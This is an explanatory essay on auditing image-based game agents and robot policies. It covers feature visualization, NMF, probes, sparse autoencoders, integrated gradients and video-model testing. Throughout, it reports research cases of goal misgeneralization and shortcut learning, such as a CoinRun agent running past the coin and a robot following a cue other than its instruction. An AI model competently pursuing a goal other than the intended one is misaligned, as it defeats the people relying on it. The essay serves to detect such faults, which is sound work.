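# Locating features in what pixel-based agents see, and using them to audit game-playing and robot policies

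## What an audit of an agent that acts from images must find out

Some artificial agents use a neural network to turn images into actions. A game-playing program might receive only the picture on the screen, while a robot arm might receive camera images and a written instruction. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its actions succeed often enough, so nobody writes the rules it follows. Developers can learn from a good training record that the actions worked, but not what in the image they depended on or whether they will still work when the scene changes.

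An audit should supply some of that knowledge before anyone deploys the agent. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency. An auditor can examine the inside of the network to find what it detects, tie each detected thing to a region of the image, and measure whether it drives the action. Or the auditor can change the scene and watch what the agent does, without looking inside the network.

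### Two kinds of agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a typical game-playing agent by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. The agent plays CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin at the end of the level, and the computer generates each level afresh. The network receives a single frame of 64 by 64 pixels and has no memory of earlier frames, so the game shows the character's speed in two small squares in the top left corner. The frame passes through five convolutional layers, which scan it for local patterns, and then three more layers, the last of which outputs ten numbers. Nine of these form the policy, which sets the probabilities of the nine available actions, and the program draws the next action from them. The tenth is the value function, an estimate of future reward. Since CoinRun rewards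 only reaching the coin, this is in effect the estimated chance of finishing the level, with later success counting slightly less. The two outputs share all the earlier layers, but choosing an action does not require the value function.

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is built from a model already trained on images and text. The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind describes one in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). It receives images from four cameras (above the table, at the side and on each wrist) and an instruction to place an object somewhere. It outputs the next second of movement for two arms, at 50 commands a second. It learned from twelve months of recordings of people operating the robots by remote control.

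For each input, every layer of such a network computes a large set of numbers, called its activations. In a convolutional layer, these form a stack of grids laid over the image. Each grid is called a channel and has one number per image position. The third convolutional layer of the CoinRun network has 32 channels. VLA policies generally use a transformer, which cuts the image into small squares. Each transformer layer holds a list of numbers, or vector, for each square, called a patch token. The same layer also holds tokens for the words of the instruction and for parts of the coming movement, as Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*.

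People can rarely interpret a single number from a patch token, because the network represents more things than it has numbers for and each number contributes to many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space (fixed weighted sums of the numbers) that respond to something specific. A coin feature, for example, is a sum that is high where there is a coin and low elsewhere. In the CoinRun network, the useful sums lay close to single channels, which made them easy to find. They are harder to find in robot policies.

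### Two faults, and ordinary incompetence

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Suppose an owner rewards a dog for fetching the newspaper, which always lands on the doormat. One morning the paper lands in the hedge, and the dog runs past it to the doormat and brings back a leaflet. The dog still runs and fetches as well as before. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended objective, which the reward expresses, from the behavioural objective, which the agent appears to optimise. Among other agents, they trained one in CoinRun that runs past the coin to the end of the level.

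Spurious reliance means that an agent's action depends on something that merely accompanied success in training. A learner driver who has practised on only one road may brake when she sees the billboard before the crossing, not when she sees the red light. If the billboard is taken down, she drives through the red light. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls this fault shortcut learning. It divides what the robot receives into factors that should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and factors that should not, such as viewpoint and background. When the two groups are correlated in the training data, a policy can learn to act on the wrong one.

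In their demonstration, they further trained an existing robot policy on two sets of recordings. One set always paired viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other always paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When they then gave the robot instruction D from viewpoint A, it carried out instruction C. Because each set has only one viewpoint and one instruction, the viewpoint fully determines the instruction (their measure of association is 1, its maximum), so a policy can ignore the words without doing worse in training.

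Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization overlap. That robot did something competent and wrong, so an observer of the one trial could just as well say that it had the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) argue that the shortcut replaces the way of choosing actions in shortcut learning, and the reward itself in goal misgeneralization. The distinction matters for testing because an agent with a substitute goal should keep reaching it from new starting points and around new obstacles, whereas an agent that has lost its spurious cue may flounder.

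An agent that merely flounders has neither fault. Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun player fails about one level in 200, in one case because a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw from view and the network had no memory of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows incompetence and a wrong goal in the same agent. Training had rewarded the agent for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it had learned to follow an expert companion. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a companion that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would bring that capability out. Otherwise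 they call it a failure of capability.

Langosco and colleagues quantify the same distinction by comparing how probable an agent's path is under a mixture of goal-pursuing agents with how probable it is under a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading to where the goal used to be was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for the path of a policy that had memorised one route and behaved randomly off it. They acknowledge that the method quickly becomes unworkable in larger environments, because it sums over every candidate goal and policy.

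Both definitions concern behaviour, and Shah and colleagues say explicitly that theirs does not require the agent to represent a goal internally. An auditor who searches the activations for a goal and finds none therefore cannot conclude that the agent falls outside these definitions.

### Three questions about a located feature

Suppose an auditor has found a feature that seems to detect coins, and has a heatmap that is bright over the coin. Before concluding that the agent sees the coin and goes for it, the auditor must answer three separate questions: where in the image the feature responds, which pixels caused the response, and whether the response changes the action.

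The auditor can get the first answer by laying the grid of activations over the frame. The coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found also responds strongly in the top left corner, where there is never a coin, whenever the character is moving right at full speed, which turns the first speed square white. The name "coin" is therefore wrong for the feature's responses in that corner, though it is fair elsewhere on the screen.

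A feature's response can depend on pixels outside the highlighted spot. Judging by the layer sizes of the CoinRun network, one position in the third convolutional layer draws on a window of 24 by 24 pixels, about a seventh of the frame. In a transformer, the area can be even wider because the layers pass information between tokens, so a patch token may carry information from the far side of the image or from the instruction. To learn which pixels mattered, the auditor has to change pixels or calculate how the response would vary with them. Hilton and colleagues found one false response of this sort, in which a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall set off the coin feature.

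The false coin raised the value function from 95% to 98% for a single frame, but the agent's behaviour did not change. A feature can therefore respond, and even change one of the network's outputs, without affecting what the agent does. Spatial attribution, which divides an output among regions of the image, improves on a plain map of activations because it weights each response by its effect on that output. An audit of the agent's actions should apply it to the policy's output, because the value function estimates the agent's prospects and the policy does not necessarily use that estimate.

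The usual way to test whether a feature affects an agent's actions is to intervene on it. Ahmed and colleagues name a robot feature only if a recorded fact, such as the arm moving down next, holds almost every time the feature is on. They make clear that such a name describes when the feature is on, not whether the policy acts through it. So they also clamp features, fixing each at a high strength while the robot runs. In OpenVLA, one of the policies they studied, clamping made the arm move the named way in at least 92% of steps for twelve of the fourteen motions they tried, compared with at most 25% without the clamp.

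People use "heatmap" for several different pictures, which causes much of the confusion about them. A map of a feature's activation shows where the feature responds. A saliency map computed for that feature shows which pixels affect the response. A saliency map computed for the policy's output shows which pixels affect the action, but not which feature carried the effect. None of these maps shows the purpose of the action. For example, an agent might be sensitive to a coin because the coin marks the end of the level, and the maps would not reveal that reason. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018) presented saliency maps as a way to see whether game-playing agents decide for the right or wrong reasons, which is a lot to expect of these maps.

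### The case for looking inside and the case for only watching

The first argument for looking inside the network is that nobody can test every scene. Casper and colleagues make this argument against black-box audits, in which the auditor can only choose inputs and see outputs. There are too many possible inputs to try, so testers use rules of thumb to decide which are relevant, and the results reflect the testers' assumptions. The number of tests grows quickly even in a simple environment. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes eight squares wide, then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects. Their 24 objects make 276 pairs, which at 100 episodes per pair comes to 27,600 episodes per agent, or about 8.2 million in all. Testing three objects at a time would have meant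 2,024 combinations.

A worse difficulty is that the available scenes may not distinguish the intended goal from its rival. Abdel Sadek and colleagues imagine a mouse whose cheese usually lies in the corner of a maze. They call a level non-distinguishing if every best way of reaching the wrong goal (the corner) is also a best way of reaching the right one (the cheese). Let α be the share of training levels that do distinguish the two, and scale the total reward on each level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always heads for the corner loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If α is one in a thousand, the shortfall is at most 0.001, and ordinary training may well stop at this policy. A tester who draws scenes from the same source will rarely see a level that distinguishes the goals either.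 To do better, the tester must already suspect that the corner matters, and examining the inside of the network might give them a reason to suspect it.

Examining the network's features may also help distinguish failures that look the same from outside. Ahmed and colleagues point out that when a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged where the bowl was or decided to close too early. If the feature for "closing next" is on while the feature for "gripper near bowl" is off, they diagnose an early decision. This diagnosis depends on both features being named accurately.

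A shifted test, such as moving the coin, is more direct than looking for features, which is a reason to run it first. If the worry is that an agent heads for the corner, an auditor can put the cheese somewhere else and run the simulator. This separates things that always occurred together in training, and it measures the behaviour the auditor cares about without requiring anyone to name a feature or interpret a map. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses what access auditors need, treats the ability to query the trained model as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because the same training data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. It compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the network's weights to being able to inspect every component as well.

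The large number of possible scenes is less of a problem if an agent's behaviour has some order to it, because a tester could then sample some scenes and forecast others. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted the scores on three quarters of the object pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining quarter. They were right for about 90% of those pairs. However, the forecasts covered new pairings of objects that the agents had already met in other tests, and they would not reveal the effect of a cue that nobody thought to vary.

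Robots are harder to audit by their behaviour because physical trials are slow and sometimes dangerous. An alternative is to test the policy in a video model, which predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. The Gemini Robotics Team edits the first image, adding a soft toy or swapping the target object, and lets the policy act in the predicted video. The team checked the system against more than 1,600 real trials. For its strongest policy, the predicted success rates under four kinds of change correlated with the real ones at 0.86. The videos also revealed that the policy, when told to put a pink brush in the bowl, went for the more familiar banana. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report a correlation of 0.989 with real-world evaluation for a similar system.

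These correlations are strong evidence that video models can rank policies or conditions. But an auditor usually has one policy and wants to know how often it will fail, and the evidence that video models can predict this is weaker. The Gemini team's predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, its episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared in the video from nowhere. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) reports that its simulator overestimated the performance of policies whose actions were unlike those in its training data, which are the cases where an auditor would look for failures.

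Inspection and testing can work together. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that crosses a grid to a goal that is always in the same corner, past lava that never moves. Its policy is a decision tree, a branching set of rules that a person can read. Reading the rules was enough to show that the agent had learned this one layout rather than the general task. Tests confirmed this, as the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The study classes this as goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck is closer to a failure of competence. A network that acts from images has no such rules to read. Its auditor must turn thousands of activations per frame into something a person can name before knowing whether this reveals anything that an afternoon of moving objects around would not.

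## Breaking a layer into features and placing them on the screen

The third convolutional layer of Hilton and colleagues' network computes 32,768 activations for each frame of CoinRun (32 channels, each a 32 by 32 grid). The frame has only 12,288 numbers (64 by 64 pixels in three colours), so the layer is initially harder to read than the picture. To make the activations readable, Hilton and colleagues chose a layer, found a few directions in it that respond to something specific, named each direction from examples, and drew its response over the frame.

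### Choosing the layer

They examined all five convolutional layers and found features much easier to interpret in the third, which they call layer 2b, than in the others. There, separate features detected coins, buzzsaws and moving enemies. They attribute this to CoinRun varying its objects' positions and little else. The level generator rearranges walls, coins and enemies, but it uses a small set of images and a few simple rules for movement. The early layers can therefore rely on memorised arrangements of coloured pixels, and the late layers seem to hold hard-to-interpret mixtures of several objects. But because the layout keeps changing, the network has to recognise each object wherever it appears.

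The network's design also helped. Hilton and colleagues adapted it from the IMPALA architecture and cut the convolutional layers from 12 to 5. This seemed to be their most important change, because it gathered the object detectors in one layer instead of spreading them over several and mixing them with less readable features. The network of the agent in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which collects keys to open locks on its way to a gem, was similarly cut from 15 convolutional layers to 5. An auditor usually receives a finished agent and cannot remove layers, so with a deeper network the auditor should expect to search several layers and may find detectors for the same object in more than one.

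### How precisely a response can be placed

Each position in a convolutional layer depends on a square window of the frame, and we can calculate the window's width from the published list of layers. Let r be this width and j the distance between neighbouring windows, both in pixels. Both are 1 at the input. A convolution with a filter k positions wide adds (k − 1) × j to r. Pooling, which merges each block of two by two positions into one, adds j to r and then doubles j.

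| Step | Window width r | Spacing j |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution, 7 wide | 7 | 1 |
| Pooling | 8 | 2 |
| Second convolution, 5 wide | 16 | 2 |
| Third convolution (layer 2b), 5 wide | 24 | 2 |
| Pooling | 26 | 4 |
| Fourth convolution, 5 wide | 42 | 4 |
| Pooling | 46 | 8 |
| Fifth convolution, 5 wide | 78 | 8 |

A window in the fourth convolutional layer covers more than two fifths of the frame. In the fifth, the window is wider than the frame, so a response there is little help in locating anything. Layer 2b is a good compromise because its windows are large enough to hold a whole coin but small enough to narrow down its position.

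Even so, a heatmap of layer 2b looks more precise than it is. Each cell covers two by two pixels on the screen, but it responds to a window 24 pixels wide and 24 high, so the pixels that activated it may lie up to 11 pixels outside the cell on any side. The windows also overlap heavily. They are spaced two pixels apart, so two windows side by side share 22 of their 24 columns, and a pixel away from the edges of the screen lies in 144 windows (12 across by 12 down).

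They will usually be closer than that, because more routes through the layers start in the middle of the window than at its edge. If we ignore the choice of channel, 841 routes connect each of the four central pixels to the position in layer 2b, compared with one for each corner pixel. If the weights were similar in size, the central pixels would dominate. But training can give the outer pixels large weights, so the count is only a guide.

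A detector can also activate at a consistent offset from its object. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a channel that marks each target one square away from its true position. With this shift corrected, the channel's precision and recall were both about 98%. An auditor who sees a bright spot beside a coin should measure the usual offset on frames where the coin's position is known before concluding that the network is responding to a wall next to the coin.

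Stretching the grid of activations to the size of the frame can introduce an error of its own. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, work out the distance between a pixel's true position and the place where the stretched map shows it. For a filter L pixels wide that moves S pixels at a time across an image W pixels wide, the horizontal displacement is

D = mS(1 − 1/c) + l(1 − S/(Lc)), where c = 1 + (S − L)/W.

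Here m is the window's number in its row, counting from 0, and l is how far into the window the pixel lies. For an image 84 pixels wide and filters 8 pixels wide that move 4 pixels at a time, the row has 20 windows and c is 20/21. For the last window, the first term is 76 × (1 − 1.05), or −3.8, so the map shows the start of that window almost four pixels too far to the right. If the filters do not overlap (S = L), c is 1 and both terms are zero.

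Judging from its published pictures, the CoinRun network's convolutions appear to pad the edges of each grid. If they do, a grid of 32 stretches to 64 by a factor of exactly two, so there is no drift across the image, although the windows still overlap.

Pham and Cangelosi build the alignment into the agent instead. The first part of their feature extractor uses filters that do not overlap, so each position depends only on its own patch of the image. Two small layers reduce the numbers at each position to a single score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The network multiplies each position's numbers by its weight, then passes them to ordinary overlapping convolutions, which learn more efficiently. The grid of weights serves as the heatmap.

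The agent played about as well with the new extractor as with a version that used overlapping filters throughout. Over 57 Atari games, with human performance set at 100%, one average was 157% for the new extractor and 146% for the overlapping version, and another was 944% and 955%. The published table labels the larger figures medians and the smaller ones means, but the labels are probably swapped. An agent with only the non-overlapping part did worse on both averages.

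The evidence that the maps are more accurate is weaker. Pham and Cangelosi judged them by eye and did not measure how far the bright spots lay from the objects. Their agent receives four consecutive frames at once, so a moving ball leaves a trail on the map. A single map also doesn't show which feature responded at a given place. Because the map is part of the network, an auditor can use it only if the developer trained the agent with it.

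### Finding directions worth naming

The easiest way to find features is to look at the channels one at a time. This works when each feature has its own channel, which is nearly true of some networks. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected by hand all 96 channels in the recurrent layers of a Sokoban-playing network and could label 75 of them. Most of those represented plans; for example, a channel might be high on every square from which the agent was going to push a box to the right. Automatic labelling supported the result on four other networks trained from different random starting points.

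To check the labels, they then wiped what the 59 plan channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and wiping a random 37 of the plan channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped does not fully explain the difference. The other 37 included the 21 unlabelled channels, so an auditor cannot assume that unlabelled channels have no effect.

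When single channels are not enough, researchers can use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to look for useful combinations of them. Hilton and colleagues sampled a few thousand frames from play and arranged the activations of layer 2b in a matrix X, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. For 2,000 frames, X has about two million rows and 32 columns. NMF approximates X as the product WH of two smaller matrices with no negative entries. Each row of H is a direction, which mixes the channels in fixed proportions. The matching column of W gives the strength of that direction at every position in every frame, so the 1,024 strengths for one frame can be put back into a 32 by 32 grid and laid over the picture.

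With 16 directions, this mostly picked out scenery. Several directions responded to the ends of platforms, and others to walls, steps, the edges of boxes or the edge of the screen. One responded to coins, one to buzzsaws, and another to both buzzsaws and platforms. Much of the scenery presumably has little effect on whether the agent finishes the level, so Hilton and colleagues applied NMF to attributions instead. An attribution is the share of the value function that a method called integrated gradients credits to an activation. Attributions can be negative, so they separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows. Four directions were now enough: one responded to buzzsaws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to anything (agent or enemy) moving right.

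Factorizing attributions is the better choice for an auditor who wants a short list, but the list depends on the output chosen. The four directions are the ones that matter to the value function. An auditor worried about actions can repeat the factorization with attributions of the policy's outputs. The list also favours common events, because every frame counts equally. In unusual frames, such as the one where the network mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw, a significant part of the attribution often lay outside all the NMF directions. Hilton and colleagues display that part separately as a residual. If it is large, the named features do not account for what happened in the frame, and an auditor may care about exactly these unusual frames.

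After using NMF or inspecting channels, the auditor still has to work out what each direction responds to. With a linear probe, the auditor chooses a concept first, labels some positions (coin here, no coin there), and fits a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the labels. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies linear probes to a Sokoban player that sees a symbolic board instead of pixels. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

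A probe may work out the answer for itself from information the network merely passes along. To test for this, Bush and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board, and it did far worse than the probe on the activations. They also compared probes that read one position with probes that read a three by three block. On the activations, the larger block helped very little, so the information about a square is stored at that square's position. This comparison is useful for checking that a heatmap is in the right place. The main limitation of probes in an audit is that they find only what someone thought to label, so they can miss a spurious cue that nobody thought of.

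A layer may also represent more things than it has channels, a condition called superposition. Neither single channels nor a handful of NMF directions can then separate them all. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can, in principle, because it may have many more features than the layer has channels. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the following form, where x is the vector of activations at one position:

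f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc, turns x into a longer list f(x) with one number per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder, W_dec, rebuilds the activations as x̂ by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The offsets b_enc and b_dec are also learned. Training minimises the loss

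‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

in which the first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations and the second is λ times the sum of the feature strengths. As Ahmed and colleagues note, a larger λ leaves fewer features on at each position.

If a feature's direction d has length 1 and the other features leave a remainder r to explain, the strength f that minimises ‖r − fd‖² + λf is r·d − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The second term therefore keeps the feature off unless r extends more than λ/2 along d, and makes the feature too weak by λ/2 when it is on. Another design avoids this weakening by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the rest to zero. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which applies SAEs to robot policies, keeps 64 per token.

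SAEs need no labels, and their features can be more specific than single channels. But an SAE is another network to train and check, and much of its capacity can go unused. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, trained SAEs on deep Q-networks that had learned a simple task. The SAEs had some interpretable features and many "dead" ones that never activated. SAEs trained on the best-performing networks tended to have a consistent number of dead features, which may mean that the task needs only a limited number of live ones.

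For a small convolutional agent, breaking a layer into SAE features may add nothing to what single channels already show. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* compared channels, linear probes and SAE features on the same layer, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. For predicting that the agent would move left next, a single channel scored 85.1, a linear probe 85.0 and an SAE feature 76.2. For target squares, the channel scored 97.8 and the SAE feature 98.0. All the interpretable SAE features that the researchers found already existed in single channels. Channels also worked better than probes when Taufeeque and colleagues altered activations to make the agent take a different action. Changing the box-movement channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and using a probe's directions worked in 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%.

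An auditor of such an agent can reasonably start with the channels and a factorization of attributions, then add probes for the particular objects under suspicion. These results come from layers with only 32 channels, in simple games, so they don't show what would work on the wide layers of a robot policy.

When the four methods are used only to find directions, none of them shows that the agent uses what it represents, so the auditor still has to intervene on any direction that looks important.

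### Giving a direction a name

An NMF direction is a list of 32 weights, which a person can't interpret without seeing what the direction responds to. For networks trained on photographs, a popular way to show this is to start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels to strengthen the response. Hilton and colleagues tried this method, called gradient-based feature visualization, on CoinRun and got featureless clouds of colour in every layer except the first.

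They tried to fix it by randomly shifting the image between adjustments by varying amounts, penalising extreme colours, trying different objectives, and targeting NMF directions instead of single channels. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated pictures for its objects, and on images with added noise. None of these changes made a noticeable difference. They suspect that the game can be solved by detecting small arrangements of pixels, and that such detectors behave unpredictably on images unlike those in the game. The brief mistake over the yellow-brown background shape is consistent with this, since the shape would have needed to resemble a coin in only a few pixels. If they are right, an auditor should be wary of relying on such a detector once the game's graphics change.

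A simpler method worked. Hilton and colleagues took a few thousand frames spaced well apart in play, found the positions where each direction responded most strongly, and cut out the patch of the frame around each one. They limited how many examples could come from the same position, so that one corner of the screen would not fill the display. A person then looked at the patches and wrote a label. Some of the labels are tentative, such as "Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?".

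Labels made this way can be too generous, because they rest on the strongest responses in one collection of images. Stevens and colleagues looked for a feature that recognises Brazil in DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions. They found one that responded to Brazilian scenes, but the images that activated it most in a standard collection showed lamps. Before accepting the label "coin", an auditor should check both what the feature responds to and whether it responds to coins that the label-writer did not choose. Weak and middling responses are worth sampling too.

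Unlike a photograph, a CoinRun frame always has the character in the centre and the speed squares in the top left corner, so one direction can mean different things in different places. To detect this, Hilton and colleagues also made a mosaic the shape of the screen. For each position in the grid in turn, they chose the frame with the strongest response there and put its patch from that position into the mosaic, again limiting how often they used the same frame. The mosaic for the coin feature has white squares in the top left corner, which is how they discovered that the feature also responds to the character's speed.

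This double use is consistent with the network's architecture. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to part of a coin's image will also respond to a similar pattern in the corner. The later fully connected layers have separate weights for different parts of the screen, so a response in the corner can indicate speed while a response elsewhere indicates a coin.

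Most of the left half of the mosaic is blank because coins never appear there. Layer 2b should still respond to a coin on the left much as it does to one on the right, since the filter weights are the same at every position. The later layers may not use that response sensibly, because coins never appeared on that side during training. An auditor who plans to put the coin behind the character should check the detector and the agent's action separately.

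### Why some agents have readable features and others do not

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only when the agent was trained on many different game levels. They generalise this into the diversity hypothesis, that a network will usually develop interpretable features at some level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training data varies enough at that level. They argue for the "only if" on the grounds that training doesn't push a network to learn general features when it can succeed by memorising, and people can only interpret features that are fairly general. They expect the "if" to hold very often but not always, since a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

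To test the idea, they trained two agents at each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers independently judged eight features from each agent, without being told how many levels it had trained on. They looked at whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects, and whether its effect on the value function made sense. A background object, for instance, should have no effect. The table averages the published results over the two agents. The last column also averages over the two raters, and gives the lowest and highest of the four ratings in brackets.

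| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on unseen levels | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% (70–96%) |

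Every agent completed nearly all the levels it had trained on, so performance on those levels didn't reveal how much the agents differed on unseen ones. Success on unseen levels rose from 63% to 99% as the number of training levels increased. The share of interpretable features also rose, but mostly between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels. From 100 to 1,000 levels, success on unseen levels rose by 11 percentage points while the features became no easier to interpret.

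The ratings are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one rater scored the features at 52.5% and the other at 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements were subjective and that raters could sometimes guess the number of levels, because an agent trained on few levels has a recognisably smooth value function. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which tends to favour the trend. They call the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment used two agents for each number of training levels, all playing one game. It makes it plausible that readable features and success on new levels both increase with the variety of training, but it cannot establish that either causes the other, or that an agent with readable features is pursuing the right goal.

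### When no feature can be named

An auditor who cannot interpret any of an agent's features should first test the agent on levels it has not seen. The result may explain why the features are unreadable. In an agent trained on only 100 levels, Hilton and colleagues found that the value function rose smoothly towards the end of each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and that its features picked out irrelevant background objects. If success drops sharply on unseen levels, the auditor has found a serious fault and can report it without interpreting any features.

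If the agent copes well with new levels, its features may be in other layers, which the auditor can try. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the convolutional layers of several agents to random values, froze them, and trained only the layers that followed. These agents could still learn Atari games. Two of three agents trained this way on Pong, a bat-and-ball game, reached expert scores. Their convolutional layers were never trained, so an auditor would find no learned ball detector there.

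The next layer had 64 units, and the three agents used only 5, 7 and 11 of them, whereas agents with trainable convolutions used 55 or more under matched conditions. So few active units are much easier to examine than a whole convolutional layer, though each may still respond to a mixture of things. Norton's results come from a few agents in simple games, but they show that an agent can be competent even when its convolutional layers are unreadable.

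Probes are also worth trying at this stage, both for the objects the agent is supposed to use and for any it might be using by mistake. Each probe needs a comparison probe trained on the raw pixels. If the probe on the activations does no better than the one on the pixels, the auditor has no evidence that the network represents the object. The network might still use the object, but represent it in a form that a weighted sum of activations cannot pick out.

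If all of this fails, the auditor has to rely on shifted tests and should report which layers and methods produced nothing. If the search mostly succeeds, the auditor should still report what remains unexplained, because an agent's dependence on the wrong object could lie there. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of their 96 channels, and the CoinRun raters gave the features an average of 84% even at 100,000 levels.

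## Measuring how much a located feature matters to the agent's output

Suppose a CoinRun frame shows a coin, a platform and a buzzsaw, the features for all three are active, and the value function estimates a 94% chance of finishing the level. A feature's strength doesn't show how much it contributed to the estimate, because the later layers may make little use of a strong response. Hilton and colleagues measured the contributions by dividing the estimate among the 32,768 activations of layer 2b. Each activation belongs to one channel and one position, so they could add up the shares by feature or by place on the screen.

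### Dividing an output among activations

Let V(x) be the value function's output for frame x, A(x) the list of activations in layer 2b, and F the function the network applies to those activations to produce that output. Then V(x) = F(A(x)).

A simple way to credit an activation is to multiply it by its gradient, which is the rate at which F changes with that activation while the others stay fixed. But a gradient describes F only near the current activations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit for the output even though it is the only input.

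Their method, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along a path from a starting point, called the baseline, to the actual values. They applied it to inputs such as pixels and words. Hilton and colleagues applied it to the hidden layer, with a baseline at which every activation is zero. The path scales all the activations up together, so that at a fraction α of the way they equal αA(x). Writing a for A(x), the share of activation i is

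share_i = a_i × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a_i)(αa) dα

or the activation multiplied by its average gradient along the path.

When α increases by a small amount dα, each activation rises by a_i dα, so F changes by the sum over i of a_i × (∂F/∂a_i)(αa) dα. Adding these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the whole change in F along the path, F(a) − F(0). Adding the same changes one activation at a time gives the sum of the shares, so the shares sum to F(a) − F(0), which is V(x) − F(0). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

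For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, with F(a₁, a₂) = a₁a₂ + a₁, so that F(2, 1) = 4 and F(0, 0) = 0. On the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the activations are 2α and α. The gradient with respect to a₁ is a₂ + 1 = α + 1, which averages 1.5, and the gradient with respect to a₂ is a₁ = 2α, which averages 1.

| | First activation | Second activation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | |
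| Gradient times activation | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Average gradient on the path | 1.5 | 1 | |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Gradient times activation overshoots because the term a₁a₂, which equals 2, needs both activations, and the method credits the whole 2 to each. Integrated gradients give each activation 1.

These shares do not predict the effect of removing an activation. Setting the first to zero lowers F by 4, not 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 2, not 1. Shares can also overstate the effect. If F is a₁ + a₂ capped at 1, and both activations are 1, each gets a share of one half, but removing either one alone changes nothing because the other keeps F at 1. A network with two detectors for the same object might behave like this, so a large share on a map is only a reason to test the feature by removing it.

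### The choice of path and baseline

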